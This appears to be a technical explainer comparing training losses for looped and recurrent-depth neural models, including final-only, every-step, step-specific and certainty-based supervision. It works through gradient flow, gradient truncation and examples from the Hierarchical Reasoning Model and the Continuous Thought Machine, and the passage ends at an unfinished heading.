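# Training a recurrent model on every internal step or only on its final output: error revision and learned computation

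## What is supervised, and at which steps?

Most neural networks pass an input once through a stack of layers, each with its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A recurrent-depth model instead applies a single block of layers repeatedly to its own output, so it can compute for longer without getting bigger. When the block consists of transformer layers, the design behind today's language models, researchers call the model a looped transformer. Such a model can give an answer after every pass through the block, though users normally see only the last one. Whoever trains it has to decide which answers to score and what to score them against. One option is to score only the last answer. Another is to score every answer, which can be done with several quite different training methods.

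### The model and its readouts

Write x for the input and hₜ for the hidden state, the vectors that the model holds after t passes through its block. The model starts from h₀, an encoding of x, and computes

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, x), for t = 1, 2, …, T.

Each application of F is one internal step and uses the same weights. Other names for it in papers are loop, tick, iteration and recurrence. An output layer turns hₜ into the readout yₜ, which gives a probability for each possible answer.

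F takes x as an input because many designs feed the input back in at each step. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (Kuo, Chayti and colleagues, 2026) adds the encoded input to the hidden state before each pass, so the block can refine its state while still having access to the input. Other designs use x only at the start. In the graph models of *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026), the hidden state has to carry the whole problem from one step to the next.

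A model receives no new data between internal steps, whereas an ordinary recurrent network reading a sentence receives a new word at each step. *Continuous Thought Machines* (Darlow, Regan and colleagues, 2025) describes this internal timeline as decoupled from the data, so the image or maze stays the same while the model works on it. A looped language model has both kinds of step. In Ouro, a family of such models described in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), every loss term has two indices, one for the position in the text and one for the internal step at that position.

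In written chain of thought, a model produces its intermediate steps as text and then reads that text back, so a chain of N tokens (words or pieces of words) requires N sequential runs of the model, as Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*. By contrast, a looped model's internal steps produce no text. Whatever it has worked out by step 3 is in h₃, and an observer can learn about it only by applying the output layer early or probing the vectors in some other way.

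### One loss, many variants

Training needs a number that measures how bad a readout is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the readout gives to the target:

ℓ(yₜ, target) = −ln yₜ(target).

A readout that assigns a probability of 0.96 to the target has a loss of 0.04. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.61, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Training adjusts the block's weights to lower the total loss.

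With T readouts there are T such numbers, and a general loss adds them up:

L = Σₜ wₜ · ℓ(yₜ, targetₜ).

The weights wₜ and the targets can both vary. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) uses almost this formula, with weights that sum to one and do not depend on the input. It tests both equal weights and a geometric series that gives early steps more weight. If a step's weight is zero, no loss is applied directly to its readout, but the step still runs and later steps build on its output.

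Final-only supervision gives the loss at the last step a weight of one and the loss at every other step a weight of zero. According to *Best-of-Depth* (2026), this is an established approach for looped models with a fixed number of steps. It is also the obvious extension of ordinary training, since a plain network has only one output to score.

Every-step supervision with a repeated target scores each step's readout against the same final answer and gives every step a positive weight in the loss. It uses the dataset's existing labels, so nobody has to specify how to solve the problem. *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026), which applies looping to models that fill in masked text, gives two reasons for this approach: every pass gets a direct learning signal, and the intermediate predictions become meaningful in their own right.

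With step-specific targets, each readout is trained to match the result that a chosen procedure would have reached by that step, so the trainer must choose a procedure and be able to compute its intermediate results. Wu and colleagues do this for eight-hop walks on a graph, where the target at step t is the node reached after t hops. Their stepwise loss is ℓ₈ + (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ₇)/7, which gives the last step as much weight as the other seven combined.

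Some models are scored at several spaced steps, rather than at one step or all of them. Kaloga, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scaling for ASR with Depth-Conditioned Looped Transformers*, train a speech recogniser whose default version runs 12 internal steps. They average the loss over steps 4, 8 and 12, with the full transcript as the target each time. (The loss is CTC, which replaces cross-entropy when the training data do not mark which stretch of sound belongs to which letter.) They reason that a loss at every step pushes each step to behave as a complete recogniser, whereas three unscored steps between the scored ones leave room for refinement.

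A trainer can also choose the exit step at random. For each example, the program draws a step τ from a distribution π and applies the loss only to that step's readout. The expected loss is Σₜ πₜ ℓₜ, which is the general formula with wₜ = πₜ and a repeated target. Random exit is therefore closer to every-step supervision, because it gives a noisy estimate of the same weighted sum without scoring every readout, even though each single update resembles final-only supervision with a different T. Which steps receive a loss depends on π. To train a model to add binary numbers of n digits, Kuo and colleagues draw from a window of five steps either side of n, so the first steps of a long problem never receive a loss directly. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026), a study of looped language models, uses one draw for a whole batch of text and raises the average depth from one to its final value over the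 first three quarters of training.

The remaining variants set the loss weights according to the model's own behaviour. For each example, *Best-of-Depth* computes the loss at every supervised step and trains only on the lowest one. A softened version gives more weight to steps with lower loss, with a temperature setting that ranges from using only the best step to averaging all of them equally. Finding the best step requires the correct answer, so the same rule cannot decide when to stop once the model is in use. The Continuous Thought Machine uses a related loss that also includes the step at which the model is most certain.

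Ouro learns how much weight to give the loss at each step. A small gate estimates the probability of stopping at each step, and that probability multiplies the step's loss. Without a further term, all the weight ends up on the last step, because later steps usually have lower loss, so they gain weight, get more training and improve further. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss that favours spreading the exit probabilities across steps, which keeps some weight on the earlier readouts.

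### A walk of four hops

A smaller version of the graph task shows what each loss requires. Five nodes are joined by one-way arrows in the cycle A → D → B → E → C → A. The input lists the arrows and specifies a four-hop walk from A. The model has four internal steps to find where the walk ends, which is C.

Suppose two models both answer correctly. The walker moves one hop per step, so its readouts give the highest probability to D, then B, then E, then C. The jumper's readouts give the highest probability to C at every step. In both models, the top node always gets probability 0.96 and each of the other four gets 0.01. The table gives the target at each step and the loss each model would incur, with equal weights over the scored steps.

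| Loss | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Walker's loss | Jumper's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-only | none | none | none | C | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Repeated target | C | C | C | C | 3.46 | 0.04 |
| Step-specific target | D | B | E | C | 0.04 | 3.46 |
| Checkpoints at steps 2 and 4 | none | C | none | C | 2.32 | 0.04 |
| Random exit, here a draw of step 3 | none | none | C | none | 4.61 (3.46 on average over equally likely draws) | 0.04 |
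| Best step for each example | C, if best | C, if best | C, if best | C, if best | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The second and third rows penalize opposite models. A repeated target counts the walker's three correct intermediate nodes as confident errors, while a step-specific target does the same to the jumper's early outputs, even though they are the correct final answer. Both methods are called intermediate supervision, and both put a loss on every step. A finding about one is no evidence about the other unless the experiment included both, so a paper that reports only "supervision at every step" omits the most important detail, which is the target used at each step.

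The name also covers a third practice, in which the supervised steps are those of a written solution. Fan and colleagues place a row of extra positions between the question and the answer and train each position to hold one token of the solution. In their main method, they compute the loss at these positions only after the final pass through the block, so the earlier internal steps receive no loss of their own.

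### Earlier versions

Supervising every pass predates looped transformers. In *Deeply-Recursive Convolutional Network for Image Super-Resolution*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2015) applied one layer up to 16 times to sharpen a low-resolution image. They could not train the deep version with a loss only at the end, so they trained it to produce the full sharp image after every pass, through one shared output stage. The intermediate losses had a large weight early in training and a smaller one later, and the final image was a weighted average of all the predictions.

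In *Training Recurrent Answering Units with Joint Loss Minimization for VQA*, Noh and Han (2016) trained a recurrent model to answer questions about photographs. They reasoned that "what color is the apple on the table?" probably takes more steps than "what color is the apple?", and that nobody can say in advance how many. They therefore used the correct answer as the target at every step and summed the cross-entropies. The later steps fitted the training data better than the earlier ones but did worse on new questions, so Noh and Han switched off each step's loss once that step began to overfit, usually starting with the last steps. The trained model ran only one step to answer a new question. The extra steps were useful for training a good first step, whereas people now generally want recurrence to improve the answer over later steps.

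In *Feedback Networks* (2017), Zamir, Wu and colleagues argued that applying a loss at every iteration changes what a network represents. Their image classifier weighted these losses equally. Because it has to classify the object on its first pass, they argued, it can't spend its early layers on edges and textures as an ordinary network can, and instead develops a coarse guess that later passes refine. They also tried a loss that moves from broad categories to narrow ones, which amounts to an early step-specific target, so that the network learns to recognise a vehicle before a road bike.

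The Universal Transformer of 2019 introduced weight sharing across depth to transformers, and most later looped models build on it. These models differ in which steps the training loss covers. Ouro, which has up to 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, is trained with a loss on the output of every step, while the models in *Learning from Recurrence* are trained with a loss at one randomly drawn depth. In much of the work on small reasoning tasks, the loss is applied only to the last step.

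### What a loss permits and what training produces

Arguments about these losses often mix up three questions. The first is what a loss permits, meaning which sequences of readouts can reach its lowest possible value. Final-only supervision permits the walker, the jumper, and a model that names random nodes for three steps and then gives the right answer. As Wu and colleagues write, such a loss requires no particular sequence of intermediate steps.

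Training moves a model towards whichever available behaviour has the lower loss. Repeating the target at every step rewards early correct answers, but the model may be unable to produce them, because a single pass through a small block may not be enough to follow four arrows. Such a model will still be wrong at first and incur loss for it, though it may reduce that loss by spreading its early probabilities more evenly.

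The third question is what trained models do, which only experiments can answer. Kuo and colleagues repeatedly trained looped transformers on binary addition with fewer than 20 digits, using the same loss and architecture each time. When the number of steps matched the number of digits, some runs still added correctly far beyond 20 digits, while others failed soon after. Accuracy on the longer sums, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.122 across runs, even when each example was scored at its best step. All the runs had learned the short sums with the same loss, so the loss formula could not have been used to predict which would succeed on longer ones.

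## How does each loss send its learning signal back through the steps?

To update the weights, the training program computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight moved slightly. An early step affects a late readout only through the steps in between. The loss determines where the learning signals start, but how much of each signal reaches the early steps depends on the model.

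### Working backwards from the readouts

The standard method is backpropagation through time. The program runs all T steps forwards, stores the intermediate results, and then works backwards from the loss, computing how sensitive the loss is to each hidden state.

The Jacobian Jₜ = ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ is a matrix that gives how much each component of hₜ changes when each component of hₜ₋₁ changes slightly. Multiplying a learning signal at hₜ by Jₜ carries it back to hₜ₋₁.

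Write gₛ for the gradient of the loss at readout s with respect to hₛ. This is the signal that enters directly through the output layer. Since hₜ influences its own readout and every later one, the chain rule gives the gradient of the total loss at hₜ as a sum:

aₜ = wₜgₜ + wₜ₊₁gₜ₊₁Jₜ₊₁ + wₜ₊₂gₜ₊₂Jₜ₊₂Jₜ₊₁ + … + w_T g_T J_T ⋯ Jₜ₊₁.

Each supervised step from t onwards contributes one term to aₜ, the gradient at hₜ, multiplied by the Jacobians of all the steps between it and hₜ. The program uses the rule aₜ = wₜgₜ + aₜ₊₁Jₜ₊₁ to compute this sum in one sweep from the last step to the first, instead of computing each term separately.

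Final-only supervision sets every weight except w_T to zero, which leaves a single term:

aₜ = g_T J_T J_T₋₁ ⋯ Jₜ₊₁.

When every step has a loss, each step receives a gradient term from its own loss and from every later one. With losses only at steps 4, 8 and 12, step 1 receives three terms and step 9 receives one. If training exits at a random step τ and applies the loss only there, that loss sends back one term, starting at τ.

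The gradient for the block's weights is then Σₜ aₜBₜ, where Bₜ is the immediate effect of the weights on hₜ when hₜ₋₁ stays fixed. The steps share their weights, so all T contributions go into one update. A step with a tiny aₜ therefore still changes during training but has little influence on the direction of the change.

The target enters only through g. With cross-entropy, the gradient at the target's score (the number the output layer converts into a probability) is the target's probability minus one. At any other answer's score, the gradient is that answer's probability. In the four-hop walk from A to C, the walker's first readout gives D a probability of 0.96 and C a probability of 0.01. A repeated target of C pushes C's score up with a strength of 0.99 and D's down with a strength of 0.96. A step-specific target of D pushes D's score up with a strength of 0.04. Final-only supervision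 applies no push at this readout. Its signal starts at the last readout, also with a strength of 0.04, and passes through three Jacobians to reach step 1.

### Eight steps with a single number

Suppose that the hidden state is one number, that the model runs eight steps, that each step passes back half of the gradient it receives, and that the gradient at every readout is 1. A final-only signal crosses seven steps on its way to step 1, so it arrives as (1/2)⁷ = 1/128, or about 0.008. If the loss is the average of all eight readout losses, step 1 receives

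(1/8)(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/128) ≈ 0.249,

which is about 32 times as much. Half of that comes from step 1's own readout.

The factor of one half is only an assumption, and a Jacobian can also amplify. The table repeats the calculation for three factors.

| Factor per step | Step 1, final-only | Step 1, average of eight | Step 8, final-only | Step 8, average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.249 | 1 | 0.125 |
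| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 128 | 31.9 | 1 | 0.125 |

If signals grow on the way back, averaging the loss over the readouts makes the gradient at step 1 smaller than it is with the final-only loss. Every-step supervision therefore doesn't always strengthen the early signal, but it makes that signal less sensitive to the Jacobians. Between the top and bottom rows, the gradient at step 1 changes by a factor of 16,384 with the final-only loss and by a factor of 128 with the averaged loss.

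Real hidden states have many components, so the terms in the sum can also point in different directions and partly cancel. For the walker, a repeated target at step 1 pushes D's score down, while the loss at step 4 may push the hidden state to keep D, because the next hop starts from D.

The overall size of the gradient also matters. If the trainer adds the eight losses instead of averaging them, every number in the two averaged columns becomes eight times larger. With a factor of 0.5, the gradients summed over all the steps total 1.99 under final-only supervision and 14.0 under the added losses. A learning rate that suits one may be far too high for the other, so an experiment that uses the same rate for both may measure the effect of larger updates. Averaging avoids the increase but cuts the signal at the last readout to an eighth. The stepwise loss that Wu and colleagues use for eight-hop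 walks keeps the last readout at full weight, so its weights sum to two, compared with one for final-only supervision. AdamW, a common optimiser, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which cancels most of a constant factor but doesn't change the balance between steps. A fair comparison requires tuning the learning rate separately for each loss.

### Measurements in a looped language model

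*Learning from Recurrence* (2026) measured these quantities in a real model. Its looped models come from OLMo-2 1B, a language model with 16 transformer layers. The first seven layers run once, the next four form the repeated block, and the last five run once to produce the readout. The measurements use a version trained at random depths, averaging four passes, and 64 solutions that the model itself wrote to maths problems.

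For each solution, the researchers held the state after the first pass fixed and computed the gradient that reaches it from a loss placed after one, two, three or four passes. The gradient from a loss after two passes is 32% as large as the direct, one-pass gradient, and the gradient from a loss after four passes is 7.3% as large. A constant factor of about 0.42 per pass would give the same four-pass figure, which is close to the halving in the scalar example.

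The gradient's direction also changes, which a scalar model can't show. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity between the direct gradient and the one from two passes is 0.10, and with four passes it falls to 0.009. So in this model, a loss at the fourth readout gives the first-pass state almost none of the guidance that a loss at the first readout would.

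The researchers treated the shared block as four identical copies and measured each copy's gradient to see which passes shape the weight update. When the loss was applied after the fourth pass, that pass accounted for 59.1% of the summed gradient sizes and the first pass for 5.4%.

They then trained the shared block on the model's own four-pass solutions, changing only the number of passes used in training. Before this training, the model scored 56.18% with four passes on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths problems. Training with the loss after a single pass raised its four-pass accuracy to 62.70%, while training through all four passes raised it to only 56.86%. A third version ran four passes but sent the gradient through only the last one, and reached 56.63%. That version and one-pass training both send the gradient through a single use of the block but train it on different states, so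 the length of the backward path cannot explain the gap between them.

The update learned on the first pass mattered mostly on the later passes. Using the new block only on pass one gave 56.25%, while using it only on passes two to four gave 62.47%. This is possible because the steps share weights, so a learning signal from one step changes the computation at every step.

None of these runs used every-step supervision, so they don't show whether adding early losses to a final one would help. The advantage of one-pass training also depended on the model's design. In a matched model that doesn't feed the input back in at each pass, one-pass and four-pass training on the same solutions scored 54.74% and 54.81% on GSM8K, and four-pass training did better on two other maths tests.

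### What each objective costs

Full backpropagation stores the results of every step, so its memory use grows in proportion to T. Its computing time does too if the program adds the losses first and makes one backward pass. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, give a higher figure for losses at every step, proportional to T². That is right when each loss gets its own backward pass. Eight losses then need 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 backward steps instead of eight. Updating the weights after each loss requires these separate passes, because the losses are never available together under one set of weights.

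Every-step supervision also requires more computation for its extra readouts. The output layer takes little compute in a small puzzle model, but in the OLMo-2 model each readout runs five more transformer layers and computes a score for each of 100,352 tokens. Four passes with one final readout require 28 layer computations in the forward direction, and a readout after every pass would raise that to 43.

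In *Learning from Recurrence*, the one-pass training described above took 0.72 GPU-hours, compared with 1.14 for four passes, and used 14% less peak memory. The difference in GPU-hours is well short of fourfold, partly because 12 of the 16 layers lie outside the loop. When memory runs out, the program can discard intermediate results and recompute them during the backward sweep, which takes extra time but leaves the gradient unchanged. The study did this for its training runs at 8 and 32 passes.

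Gradient truncation uses even fewer computing resources, but it changes the gradient. The program carries a hidden state's value forward and treats it as a constant in the backward sweep, which programmers call detaching. In the main training run, the study sends gradients through at most the last eight passes for its models that average 8 and 32 passes. This also keeps training stable at large depths, where products of many Jacobians can explode as well as vanish.

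### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, built their training method around truncating the learning signal. The model has 27 million parameters and learns Sudoku, mazes and abstract grid puzzles from about 1,000 examples, with no written solution steps. Its low-level recurrent module updates its state at every small step. After each cycle of these steps, a high-level recurrent module uses the result to update its own state.

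Several cycles make up a segment. Training on one puzzle proceeds as follows:

1. The model runs a segment, starting from the state that the previous segment left behind.
2. The output layer reads an answer from the high-level state.
3. The program scores this answer against the full correct solution.
4. It updates the weights at once.
5. It detaches the state and passes it to the next segment.

Wang and colleagues call the repeated scoring deep supervision. The loss applies the same target at the end of each segment, and no gradient flows from one segment to an earlier one. Because the weights change between segments, each new segment starts from a state that slightly older weights produced.

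The model also truncates the gradient within each segment. Its one-step gradient runs from the output layer through the final high-level update, then the final low-level update, to the encoded input, and treats all earlier states as constants. If a segment has two cycles of two small steps, it contains four low-level updates and two high-level ones, and the gradient passes through only one of each. Memory use therefore stays constant however many steps the segment has, whereas full backpropagation would need memory proportional to the number of steps.

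The same scheme uses a learned rule to decide after each segment whether to stop. Training that rule takes an extra forward pass, as Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026) explain in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. They compare the scheme's code with that of a successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, which drops the extra pass and uses one small network for both roles. The successor still detaches the state between supervised answers, but its gradient passes back through more updates. In the version they print, the model makes three rounds of seven network updates before each answer, and the gradient passes through all seven updates of the last round.

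### What truncation removes

If the program detaches the state after every supervised step, the sum for aₜ shrinks to its first term:

aₜ = wₜgₜ.

With eight averaged losses and a factor of one half, step 1 now receives 0.125 instead of 0.249. The missing half came from later readouts and was the only part of the signal that reflected how useful h₁ was to later steps. The remaining signal trains each step only to improve the state it receives, as judged by its own readout, and gives it no credit for helping later steps.

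In the walk from A to C, moving to D on the first step is useful because the second step can then find B, and so on to C. Full backpropagation from the last readout can strengthen whatever in h₁ records D. If the target is repeated and gradients are cut after every step, the first step learns only from a loss that compares its own readout with C, so nothing trains it to store D. Truncation does less harm with step-specific targets because they include D as the target at step 1, but they help only with information that the trainer thought to include.

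Steps can still learn to work together under truncation. Later steps train on the states that earlier steps actually produce, so they can learn to use what those states contain. Because the steps share weights, every improvement also reaches the earlier steps. But the update doesn't account for how an earlier step benefits a later one, so any such benefit is a side effect.

Truncating backpropagation removes more of the learning signal when only the final output is supervised. If a model runs 32 passes, and training scores only the last answer and sends gradients back through only the last eight passes, the states after passes 1 to 24 receive no signal.

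### When one step can stand in for many

Wang and colleagues justify the one-step gradient with a result about fixed points. Suppose that repeated steps settle at a state h* that a further step leaves unchanged, so that h* = F(h*, x). A small change in the weights θ moves this fixed point. Differentiating both sides gives

dh*/dθ = J · dh*/dθ + B,

where J is the Jacobian of one step at h* and B is the immediate effect of the weights there. Solving for the unknown gives

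dh*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹B = (I + J + J² + J³ + …)B.

The exact gradient therefore depends only on the endpoint. The one-step gradient keeps only B, the first term of the series. Wang and colleagues apply this argument to both the low-level state within a cycle and the high-level state across cycles.

The argument requires a continuously differentiable step function, a state at or near a fixed point, and an invertible I − J. The series also requires the spectral radius of J, the size of its largest eigenvalue, to be below one, so that small disturbances die out over repeated steps. Even then, the first term is a good approximation only if J is small. In one dimension, the full series sums to 2 when J = 0.5 and to 10 when J = 0.9, but the one-step version gives 1 in both cases. In a real state, different directions have different factors, so the error can change the gradient's direction as well as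 its size. If one direction has a factor of 0.5 and another 0.9, they should be weighted 1 to 5, but the one-step gradient weights them equally.

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, show that the error from keeping only b terms equals Jᵇ times the full answer, so it shrinks geometrically as b grows. Keeping four terms leaves out about 6% of the answer when J = 0.5, but 66% when J = 0.9.

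They also distinguish two estimators that are easy to confuse. The first evaluates the truncated series at the endpoint, as though the model had already settled. It is valid only once a stable fixed point exists, and it destabilised training in their experiments when they used it from the start. The second is ordinary truncated backpropagation, which uses the Jacobians at the states the model visited. It is always the exact gradient of the loss as a function of the last b steps, with the earlier state held constant. As the states settle, it approaches the first estimate. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's gradient also uses visited states, so it too is the exact gradient of a loss that treats earlier states as constant. The fixed-point argument is needed only for the stronger claim that this gradient approximates the full one.

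Shorter gradients worked almost as well as full backpropagation in Huang and colleagues' language models. In 400-million-parameter models with randomly drawn depths, sending gradients through the last four or more passes gave a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) within 1% of that from full backpropagation. In later reinforcement learning on maths problems, training a 1.6-billion-parameter model with its saved final states and a five-term estimate cut the time for scoring and the backward pass from 2.77 to 1.39 seconds per update. Accuracy on GSM8K was 61.65%, against 63.20% with full backpropagation, a gap that Huang and colleagues consider within run-to-run variation. They trained each configuration with one random seed.

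### Do the states really settle?

Huang and colleagues report that the states of Huginn, a looped language model trained at random depths, approach a fixed point, while those of Ouro, a looped model with four passes, do not.

Ren and Liu tested the fixed-point assumption in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. On hard Sudoku puzzles like those in its training set, the model behaved as the theory requires: once it had found the solution, further segments did not change the answer. They then gave it complete grids with only one row or one cell blanked out. On these easier puzzles, it stayed stable only about 75% of the time. Sometimes it solved the puzzle in the first segments and then changed to a wrong answer, and sometimes it never found the one missing digit. On some hard puzzles that it failed to solve, the state wandered or oscillated without settling, so there was no fixed point to which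 the formula could apply.

Ren and Liu attribute the model's failures on easy puzzles partly to the one-step gradient. Since each segment trains separately towards the full solution, the model spends most of its training trying to solve hard puzzles in one go. It trains on nearly finished grids only once its earlier segments can produce them, so it learns late to keep a finished answer unchanged. When they added partly solved copies of the training puzzles, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared and accuracy on the hard test set rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. This supports their view that the model had too little training on easy states. It is weaker evidence against the one-step gradient, because the gradient stayed the same.

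Apparently in contrast, Huang and colleagues found that truncation can help create fixed points. They trained language models with exactly five passes and then ran them for 64. Perplexity rose by more than 25% in models trained with full backpropagation, but by at most 2% in those whose gradient covered only the last two passes. The two findings are compatible, because Huang and colleagues ran their models for longer on ordinary text, whereas Ren and Liu's failures appeared on puzzles far easier than any in training. A model can settle reliably on familiar inputs and still drift on others, and the fixed-point argument for a truncated gradient holds only for inputs on which the model settles.

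## Which losses leave a model free to be wrong at first?

A model that starts with a wrong answer has to be able to change it, and Luke Darlow, the lead author of the Continuous Thought Machine (CTM), has argued that the training loss can allow this. Sensorimotor AI's *Continuous Thought Machines and how to think about thought (Luke Darlow)* (2026) summarises a talk in which he described a loss that he spent a month refining. The loss lets the model explore different hypotheses at intermediate steps without a penalty, which Darlow called "freedom of thought". It neither averages over all the internal steps nor uses only the last one.

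A loss spread over several steps could plausibly leave a model freer to be wrong at first than an average over all steps, which penalises every early error. But it can't leave the model freer than a loss on the final output alone, which penalises no early errors. Spreading the loss can only determine which early errors are penalised and by how much.

### A target that stays the same

Palm, Paquet and Winther (2017), in *Recurrent Relational Networks*, chose a loss that penalises every wrong intermediate answer. Their hardest test is Sudoku. Each of the 81 cells has its own hidden state and exchanges messages with the 20 other cells in its row, column or box. One internal step works as follows:

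1. For each pair of connected cells, a small neural network computes a message from the two cells' hidden states.
2. Each cell adds up the messages that reach it.
3. A second small network computes the cell's new hidden state from its old one, the summed messages and the cell's original contents.
4. An output network turns the new state into probabilities for the digits 1 to 9.

The loss at step t adds up 81 cross-entropies, one for each cell:

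ℓₜ = −Σᵢ ln yₜ,ᵢ(dᵢ),

where yₜ,ᵢ is the readout for cell i and dᵢ is its correct digit. Palm and colleagues train with 32 steps and apply this loss after each of them, always against the completed grid. Once the network is trained, they use only the last readout. They give two reasons for the extra losses: a target that stays constant encourages the network to learn a procedure that converges, and a loss at every step counteracts vanishing gradients.

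The trained network solved 94.1% of the hardest puzzles, those with only 17 given digits, and a puzzle counted as solved only if every digit was right. When Palm and colleagues ran it for 64 steps instead of 32, it solved 96.6%. A procedure that converges should improve with more steps, although the result doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the message-passing design.

A one-step version of the network solved no puzzles, and even easy puzzles with 33 given digits took about ten steps. Penalising early errors therefore discourages them without ruling them out, since the network was penalised at its early steps on every puzzle and still learned to reach the answer later.

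Palm and colleagues found something similar with questions about eight coloured shapes, such as which shape is three jumps from the green one, where each jump goes to the nearest shape not yet visited. In training, they ran the network for four steps, with the final answer as the target at every step. It generally answered well once it had run at least as many steps as the question had jumps.

A repeated target does change the form that early errors take. In the Sudoku network's first step, digits already given in a row become less probable in that row's other cells, and later steps narrow the options further. The early readouts spread probability over several digits instead of confidently choosing a wrong one, which gives a lower cross-entropy on average. Suppose that the hidden state leaves three digits equally likely for some cell. Giving each a probability of one third produces a loss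 of ln 3, or 1.10. Giving one of them 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each produces a loss of 0.02 if the guess is right and 4.61 if it is wrong, which averages 3.08. A solver that eliminates candidates therefore does much better under this loss than one that picks a digit, follows it through and backtracks.

A loss on every step penalizes an early wrong guess only if the guess appears in the readout. A network could keep a trial digit in a part of its hidden state that the output network doesn't use, and the loss at that step wouldn't penalize it.

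### The Continuous Thought Machine and its loss

The CTM encodes an image once as a set of feature vectors, then runs a fixed number of internal steps. At each step, an attention layer takes a weighted mixture of the feature vectors, and a shared network combines it with all the neurons' current activations. Each neuron also has a small private network that computes the neuron's next activation from its recent inputs, typically the last 10 to 100. For selected pairs of neurons, the model multiplies the two activations at each step and sums the products over all the steps so far, with a learned decay that can discount older ones. Darlow and colleagues call this synchronisation. One linear layer turns these sums into class scores, and another turns a second set of sums into the query that determines where attention goes next. The researchers first tried to read answers from the current activations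 alone, but the neurons oscillated too much for that to be stable.

To compute the loss for one example, the training program runs all T steps and records two numbers at each. One is the cross-entropy ℓₜ against the correct class. The other is the certainty, defined as one minus the normalised entropy:

Cₜ = 1 − H(yₜ)/ln K, where H(yₜ) = −Σₖ yₜ(k) ln yₜ(k)

and K is the number of classes. Certainty is 0 when all classes are equally likely and 1 when a single class has all the probability. It doesn't involve the correct answer, so a readout can be completely certain and wrong.

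The program then finds t₁, the step with the lowest loss, and t₂, the step with the highest certainty, and averages their losses:

L = ½(ℓ at t₁ + ℓ at t₂).

The CTM's loss picks both steps separately for each example, and they are often the same step. Finding t₁, the step with the lowest loss, requires the correct answer. Finding t₂ doesn't, so the model's answer can also be taken from t₂ when the model is in use. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (Hannagan, 2026), an analysis of the CTM's released image classifier, takes the model's decision from that step. The loss term at t₁ improves the model's best prediction, while the term at t₂ trains the prediction a user would receive.

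Darlow and colleagues decided against using the last step alone because it can lead the model to produce answers only at that step. They expect their own rule to encourage useful computation at several steps, to let the model rely on late steps at first and move simpler processing to earlier ones as training goes on, and to let the amount of computation vary with the difficulty of the example. These benefits all concern when the model produces good answers, and the argument for the loss doesn't depend on final-only supervision preventing a model from changing its mind. They also observe that their image classifier seems to improve its predictions while potentially passing through incorrect ones "of low certainty", and their loss leaves an error alone only when certainty is low.

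The rule also varies between their experiments. For their LSTM baselines (an older kind of recurrent network) on two tasks, they replaced the most certain step with the last one because this made training more stable. For mazes, where the model outputs a route of up to 100 moves, they added a curriculum that trains the early moves before the later ones.

### Three paths through four steps

A two-class, four-step example with made-up numbers shows how these losses differ. Path A starts by leaning towards the wrong class and ends on the right one. Path B is the same except that its first readout is confidently wrong. Path C is path A in reverse, so it starts on the right class and ends on the wrong one.

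| Path | Probability of the correct class at steps 1 to 4 | Average of all steps | Last step only | CTM loss | Lowest-loss step and last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.45, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.02, 0.45, 0.80, 0.95 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 1.98 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.95, 0.80, 0.45, 0.30 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 0.05 | 0.63 |

The uniform average gives A and C the same loss because both have the same four numbers, only in a different order. It therefore doesn't favor a model that corrects an error over one that abandons a correct answer. In practice, later steps may still give better answers because they have had more computation.

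Final-only supervision gives A and B the same loss and C a different one. It would also give a loss of 0.05 to a model whose first three readouts were all 0.02.

The CTM loss does not penalise an early error made with low certainty, but it penalises a confident one more heavily than the uniform average does. In path A, certainty is 0.12 at step 1 and 0.71 at step 4. Step 4 has both the lowest loss and the highest certainty, so the early error adds nothing to the loss. In path B, step 1 assigns the wrong class a probability of 0.98. Its certainty of 0.86 is the highest of the four steps, so the CTM loss averages its loss of 3.91 with the 0.05 from step 4.

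The CTM loss penalises a wrong first answer only if it is more certain than every other readout, so a small change in certainty can change the loss sharply. If path B had started at 0.06, its first readout would have been slightly less certain than its last, and its loss would have stayed at 0.05. If it had started at 0.04, the loss would have been 1.64. Training can therefore remove the penalty by making the first readout a little less extreme or by pushing the last one above 0.98. Neither change requires the first readout to favour the correct class.

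In path C, step 1 is both the best and the most certain, so the CTM loss is again 0.05 and doesn't penalise the model for abandoning the correct answer later. This is reasonable for a user who takes the most certain answer, because they get the answer from step 1, where the correct answer has a probability of 0.95. But a user who reads the last step gets a wrong answer, even though the training loss was close to zero.

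The variant for the LSTM baselines, in the last column, penalises path C but neither of the early errors. Darlow and colleagues adopted it for stability, but of the losses in the table it comes closest to allowing early errors while discouraging a wrong final answer. It still would not penalise a model that had the right answer at step 2, lost it at step 3 and recovered it at step 4.

### What counts as hesitant

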